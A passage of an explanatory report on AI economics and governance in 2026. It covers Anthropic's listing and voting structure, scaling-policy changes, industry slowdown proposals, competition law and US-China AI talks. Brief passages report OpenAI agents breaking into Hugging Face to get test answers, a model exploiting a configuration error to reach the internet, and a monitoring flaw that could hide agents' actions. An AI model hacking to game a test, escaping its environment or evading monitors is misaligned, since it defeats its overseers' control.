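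A reader replying to Bostrom objects that the model would legitimise a huge reward for founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, made a catastrophe more likely. The reader says they turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. At the offer price, it was worth 1,500 times as much. Even if later share issues had reduced an early investor's stake by 80%, the gain would have been 300-fold, three times OpenAI's original cap. Bostrom answers that there should be a presumption against confiscating money people made under the existing rules, but that governments could add higher tax rates for the largest gains.

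Shareholders might also reward speed over safety. Bostrom hopes they would consider more than dividends, because AGI could affect the rest of their lives. Suppose a hasty release would raise the share price by 20% but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Someone with $10,000 of shares would gain $2,000. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the risk to that person's own life is equivalent to a loss of more than $10,000, and they should oppose the release. A founder with $20 billion of shares would gain $4 billion, far more than the cost of the same personal risk by this measure. Spreading votes widely could therefore favour caution, if shareholders understood the danger.

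Many small investors hold shares through funds that vote for them. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. Fund managers see the share price every day but have little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. The National's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that concerns about an AI slowdown pushed SpaceX's shares down to $123.60 on November 5, 2026, below their offer price of $135. One company's share price is weak evidence, especially since SpaceX also builds rockets, but it suggests how investors may view restraint.

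The host government could still take control without taking anyone's shares. Washington stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and owning shares would not have restored their access. Bostrom notes that the American government already has great influence over privately owned arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, and can block foreigners from buying large stakes in sensitive companies. A foreign shareholder may be left with little. Iran kept its shares in Eurodif but could not get uranium, and eventually lost its dividends too.

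Bostrom suggests making a takeover harder by placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments keys that they could use together to shut down the data centres in the United States. The US government might refuse, as it might refuse MacAskill's similar plan. Bostrom also accepts that the chance to buy shares would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own AGI projects today, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

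### What Anthropic's listing changed

Before 2026, only large investors could normally buy directly into OpenAI or Anthropic. Some were sovereign wealth funds, including those of Singapore and Qatar, which invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, brought it closer to Bostrom's model. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO* reported that the company expected to reserve up to 20% of the offering for individual investors in the United States and other countries, compared with 5% to 10% in a typical large American listing. People in Britain could apply through a special offer, while The National advised readers in the United Arab Emirates to buy through a broker once trading began.

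The $81.3 billion offering was still only about 5.4% of the company's value at the offer price, so individuals were due to receive at most about 1.1% of the company. Investors had reportedly asked for six times as many shares as were available, and those who received an allocation paid $83 per share. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. An investor with an allocation was therefore up 17% at the close, while one who bought at the opening price was down 13%.

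Votes are much more concentrated than income. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes Anthropic's five share classes.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public, employees and other investors | Yes | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total |
| **F** | Company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
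| **T** | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |
| **N** | Mainly business partners | Yes | Almost none |

A majority of the founders decides how to use the Class F share, so four people can settle most shareholder votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Class A shares give each founder another 1.6% of the votes, which brings the group's total to about 61%, although the founders own only about 9% of the company by value. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* adds that issuing more shares will not dilute the Class F share's votes.

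The trust chooses most of the directors, so the founders do not have full control. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to be experts in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can replace directors who refuse to do so. This check is unusual, though it gives the public and foreign governments no say.

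Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may make decisions that hurt their returns, and shareholders cannot outvote the founders if it does. This structure could let the company make a costly pause despite impatient investors, but cautious investors would be equally unable to stop a reckless decision. Bostrom's model has the same weakness if founders hold most of the high-vote shares, and founders already have strong voting control at Google, Meta and SpaceX.

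OpenAI had not gone public by late November. It filed confidential IPO paperwork in June but had not decided when to list, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Altman argued at the time that AI should be broadly distributed instead of controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). The company then postponed the listing. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. A listing would let more people share in OpenAI's profits, but it would distribute power only if the new shareholders could outvote or replace the people in charge.

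### Income, control and the incentive to invest

| Device | Effect on income | Effect on control | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's 2019 cap** | Sends extreme profits to a non-profit | Leaves the non-profit's board in charge | Deters backers of long shots |
| **Windfall Clause** | Sends part of extreme profits to people worldwide | None | Small if companies sign early |
| **Open Global Investment** | Spreads profits among those who can buy shares | Spreads votes only if ordinary shares carry enough of them | Attracts more money |
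| **Anthropic's listing** | Spreads a small part of future profits | Leaves founders and a trust in charge | Raised a record sum |

Governments could combine these devices. A listed company could pay an ordinary return on its shares and a much higher tax on profits above a set percentage of world output. Investors would know the rule before they bought, so the tax should deter them less than one imposed after the company had succeeded. But the United States would collect most of the money from American companies, and other countries would have to trust it to share that money.

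Wider ownership might also make the race less intense. A fund with equal stakes in five developers gains little when one takes business from another, and would lose heavily if any of them caused a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would resemble lower enmity between developers, which makes a disaster less likely. Real funds would have to persuade the companies to act on this shared interest, and Anthropic's founders could overrule them.

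## Attempts by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

Before 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to let competitors get ahead in the AI race under certain conditions. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was. According to Euronews (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise. Sam Altman, who compared AGI to a ring of power that month, preferred to share the technology so widely that nobody would control it.

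Anthropic's promise applied to its own models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The table summarises the policy's conditions. A "highly capable" model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

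| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
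| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic therefore does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless or secretive competitor, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

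*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if competitors did not make similar commitments. Its author, who had pushed for the new version, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

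The new conditions would suit the trust dilemma described in the first section, where each side does best to hold back if the others do. But if every company waits for strong evidence about its competitors, none of them has to hold back first. In early 2026, outsiders also had few ways to collect that evidence.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to look for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

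OpenAI paused after each incident. In August it announced that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring, which it estimated would add 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

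The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

Outsiders could check little of this. OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. At about the same time, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review they had done at OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The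 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI made both decisions alone, and neither depended on what its competitors did. In the second section's example, where models gain 15 points a year, an 11-day pause would set a developer back by less than half a point. A company can accept that loss without anyone's cooperation, but pausing for a year of safety research would set it back by 15 points, which would be harder to accept alone.

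### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. His essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter by AI employees whose title he adopted as his slogan.

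Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they have done so.

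| Step | Promise or proposal | Action by early December | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic committed itself; Altman said OpenAI would do the same | METR began work inside Anthropic | METR's published findings, apart from redactions |
| **Coordination among companies in democracies** | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Six companies signed an accord on safety checks, without a speed limit | What companies and their auditors publish |
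| **Coordination with authoritarian governments** | American talks with China, alongside export controls | The White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China | What the two governments disclose |

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

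Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, saw no need for a joint effort. He said a company that was not confident in a product's safety should not release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Withholding a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved.

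### What the evaluators may see and publish

The first step has advanced furthest. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

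Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms in detail). The main difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR, which Anthropic invited in, can only tell the public what it finds.

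Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, although it says pooled or government money should eventually replace these payments. In September, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions for independence. Developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it stands to benefit if the products it would evaluate succeed.

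METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

On November 5, METR nevertheless reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which was awkward for Amodei. Work on the report began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate further. Investors may have welcomed the news, since Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later.

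Anthropic redacted much of the report, including what was driving the acceleration. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The 1946 trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies between companies as well as states, because openness could speed up the race that inspectors are supposed to slow down.

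The finding also matters for Anthropic's policy, which treats a model as highly capable if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. METR compared this year with last year, which is a different test, but Anthropic may be close to the threshold. Crossing it would require the company to delay only if it also had a significant lead, or if its competitors had all contained the risk and it fell short of them.

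Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full employee-like access it promised. Still, six people with building passes can learn much more than readers of a company's own safety report.

### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

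None of these four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each can choose an undemanding one.

The accord's signatories will meet to set safety standards and accept that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord committed Meta and xAI to outside evaluation, which Amodei's essay alone could not do.

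### Why competitors cannot simply agree to wait

Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging, and will require government support". The difficulty is competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output, whatever their motives. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for existing ones. Anyone who proved a loss in court could recover three times the amount.

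A good motive is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous work. Judges might be more sympathetic to a narrow agreement on AI safety, but companies could not count on that. European Union law is somewhat more flexible, since companies can defend a restriction if it is indispensable to achieving benefits and consumers get a fair share of them.

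A president's informal approval would not protect the companies either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies could not defend price fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved it.

Companies have several ways to reduce the legal risk:

- Each can slow down by itself and say so publicly. This is lawful if it really decides alone, but the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that invited competitors to collude, even when nobody accepted.
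- They can agree on safety tests rather than release dates. Courts are more tolerant of common standards, though a test that no model could pass for a year would work much like an agreed delay.
- They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. Its answer would not stop customers from suing.
- The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against competition claims. It used this power for medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress designed the law to expand production, so a slowdown would fit it badly.
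- They can ask for legislation. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, and a rule that Congress imposes on every developer is not an agreement between them.

Amodei wrote that "the most effective method of pacing is via regulation", because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. Legislation is also the only item on the list that would deal with both the legal problem and the prisoner's dilemma, but it needs a Congress and a president who want a slowdown.

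### Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting period

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined such a law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. The government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

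For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. If each model helps to build its successor, a company could complete at most four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait, however fast its AI works. The rule would therefore become more restrictive as AI sped up research, though researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

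Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year and does not apply to safety work. It has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. It has suspended general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

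Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started. METR's staff may be able to see the schedule, but they might not be able to publish what they see, because Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets.

Anthropic's competitors have not visibly followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its managers had said in September that there were early signs of AI improving itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after its announcement, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that shareholders punish every delay. Investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or hoped that a law would hold back Anthropic's competitors too.

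### Whom a slowdown would favour

The timing of Amodei's campaign made people suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. *The American Conservative* predicts a cartel in which established companies can afford to comply with regulation but newcomers cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who would regulate it.

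A slowdown could help the leader. In the second section's example, a follower needs four months to close a 5-point lead. If every company halves its pace, the gap is still 5 points but takes eight months to close. A rule that applies only to models that advance the frontier, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, has the opposite effect, because the leader has to wait while the others catch up. The suspicion is therefore more reasonable for a uniform speed limit than for a waiting period on the most capable models.

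Anthropic's own six-week delay also counts against the simplest version of the charge, since a company that only wanted to protect its position would not have delayed alone. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also opposes a federal ban on stricter state rules and immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply, both of which an industry seeking protection would want. New rules would still burden small developers, but Congress could exempt anyone who trains models well below the frontier.

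Le Pogam's objection is harder to answer. An agency that could extend one company's waiting period but not another's could decide who leads. The US government showed in June that it could cut off access to a single developer's models. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit the agency's power, and Amodei would have to add them to his outline if it lacks them.

Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself. That is an argument for public control over the pace of AI, and Amodei's second essay also moves toward such control. Others, including the members of Congress who have proposed banning superintelligence, want to go further. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection applies only to a pause that leaves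 China out, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, which suggests that he would not.

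## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

A slowdown that included China would need an agreement between Beijing and Washington. The two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026, but neither promised to slow down.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to a Chinese government statement on gov.cn. Later that year, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that the two sides then held no formal discussions of AI risks until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that the Geneva meeting stalled. They want both countries to send technical experts alongside senior officials this time, and to limit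 the talks to exchanging technical practices, without negotiating an arms-control agreement.

### What the two governments agreed in September

On September 20 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

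Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25, and each government published its own account of the results. The table compares the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with the Chinese State Council's English text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
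| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| **Next meeting** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two names probably cover the same subject, because Trump's order gave "super intelligence" the legal definition of AI. Neither text separately mentions AI that far exceeds human abilities, though the American name might suggest that the two countries had begun negotiating over it.

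Both texts are very short. They contain no limits on training, no inspections and no commitment to slow down. Neither defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each government would tell the other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that, separately, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

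### From Bessent's speech to the Shenzhen meeting

In New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

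Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some basic guardrails for AI, though he told NBC that they had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

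By the end of November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working or to have published the results of a formal dialogue session in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The understanding on military AI

On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the meeting's most specific result, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks.

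Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that could have different consequences. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. If a general ordered a drone attack and the drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version because a person launched it, but it would probably break the first.

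Involving a person in a decision may achieve little if that person has only seconds to make it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. The United States also wants to expand its military use of AI and drones, and in September it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to do so.

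By November 28, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding would be very hard to verify, since a weapon that waits for human approval can look the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update could remove the requirement. It may still be useful as a public standard that each country's own officers can cite. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is also very hard to verify, but both governments have a strong interest in complying with it because neither would want its own computer to start a nuclear war.

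### What an incident channel would need

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would have fit Triolo's description, even though both companies are American, but it might not have done enough damage to fit Chan's.

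Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. During the Cold War, a government usually knew when its own forces had done something alarming, but an AI incident may begin inside a company that has not noticed it or does not want to admit it. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers 15 days to report most types of serious incident to the state, which would be far too slow in a crisis.

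A warning also has to be believable. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down part of China's power grid, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that Washington ordered the attack or that a company lost control of the agent. Suppose too that Washington would report a real accident nine times in ten. If Beijing thinks Washington would also claim an accident after six in ten deliberate attacks, a message calling the shutdown an accident lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance that it was deliberate only from 50% to 40%. If Beijing expects a false claim after only one in ten deliberate attacks, the same message lowers that estimate to 10%.

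In the more trusting case, Beijing's suspicion would rise to 90% if it received no message. A good channel could therefore make a crisis worse if Washington stayed silent because the company had not told it what happened.

Washington could make its message more convincing by sending the agent's logs, which might show that nobody had ordered the attack. But the logs could reveal how the agent broke in and what American developers can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

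### The hotline of 1963

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to reach American officials in readable form. On June 20, 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to create a direct link, which was working by August 30. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones because officials thought written messages would cause fewer misunderstandings.

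An annex to the agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio link, the machines and who would supply the codes. The 2026 texts have none of this detail. The technical connection is easy today, but the two governments still need to decide who would answer and what would count as an emergency.

The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. Leaders could use an AI channel in a similar way, to explain an alarming event before the other side responded. However, unlike Johnson, who knew why he had sent the aircraft, a president might not know why an AI agent had attacked a power grid.

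The hotline did not limit either country's weapons, and both kept adding to their arsenals. An AI channel would also leave the race largely unchanged, because it would not make restraint more rewarding or cheating easier to detect. It could reduce the chance of an accident leading to war, which would be valuable even if the race continued.

China and the United States already have direct lines between their leaders and between their defence ministries, but these have not always worked when they were most needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China's reason was political, so a better connection would not have helped. The AI channel may be more reliable if technical staff run it and use it regularly for minor incidents.

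### When rivals have shared safety technology

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods resembles past cases in which the United States shared technology for making nuclear weapons safer or more secure, including with rivals. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when this happened. It argues that complex technology is harder to share because written instructions are not enough. Scientists have to work together closely without revealing weapons secrets, which they can do only if they have built up some trust.

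One country can give another the simplest kind of help with little contact. In the 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know that it was fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a bomb without a code. Washington could share the basic idea without showing Soviet engineers an American weapon.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia protect and keep track of its nuclear material. The work was complicated, but American and Russian weapons scientists already knew each other, partly from joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests in 1988. Scientists from American and Chinese laboratories began to work together in the 1990s, but they had less time to build relationships. The Clinton administration did not share its weapon locks with China, partly because it feared revealing too much about American bombs.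 Contact between the laboratories broke down at the end of the decade, after the United States accused China of nuclear spying.

If Ding is right, the two governments could begin by exchanging simple information, such as which abilities they test for and how they classify incidents. They would find it harder to share methods for detecting a model that hides its abilities, or for stopping agents from escaping a test environment. Engineers might have to demonstrate these methods on real systems, which would expose the systems' weaknesses. The engineers would need to meet regularly for years to build the necessary trust, and a dialogue that depended on summits between the two presidents would be poorly suited to this.

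AI safety methods can also be more useful to a competitor than a nuclear lock. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful for commercial and military purposes. The safest methods to share would be ones that reveal dangerous behaviour without improving the model's abilities. Even then, a detailed test for hacking skills might help the recipient train a model that is better at hacking.

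### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump has several objections to slowing AI development, including that it would help China catch up (Boston 25 News, *Bessent*, 2026). He has also promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, similarly warns that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

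Trump is also thinking of investors. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The September agreement easily meets that condition, because companies might have to report accidents but could train and sell the same models as before.

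Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Beijing, however, says its position is to promote AI while keeping it under human control. When China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. China's official accounts of the talks contain no offer to slow down.

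Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. China would therefore have more reason to fear a uniform speed limit, while Trump's fear would be more reasonable if a waiting period applied only to the most advanced models. Negotiators could try to combine the two measures, but they would have to discuss limits, which neither government has offered to do.

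### The United Nations and the other countries

China has said it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The Security Council held a session on AI in September 2026, but it could not impose limits on China or the United States because each can veto its decisions.

The UN General Assembly, where neither country has a veto, voted in August 2025 to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who will summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all member states discuss AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and the Assembly excluded military AI from their work, so they cannot take up the understanding reached in Shenzhen.

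In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. That objection makes it less likely that Washington would accept a UN agency with inspectors.

Smaller and poorer countries have mostly asked for a say in decisions about AI and for practical help, such as training, computing power and access to models. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none of seven prominent international efforts to govern AI. The same year, more than 140 countries supported a Chinese-led resolution calling for help to build AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. The United States and China have announced nothing in their talks that would give other countries money, access or a vote.

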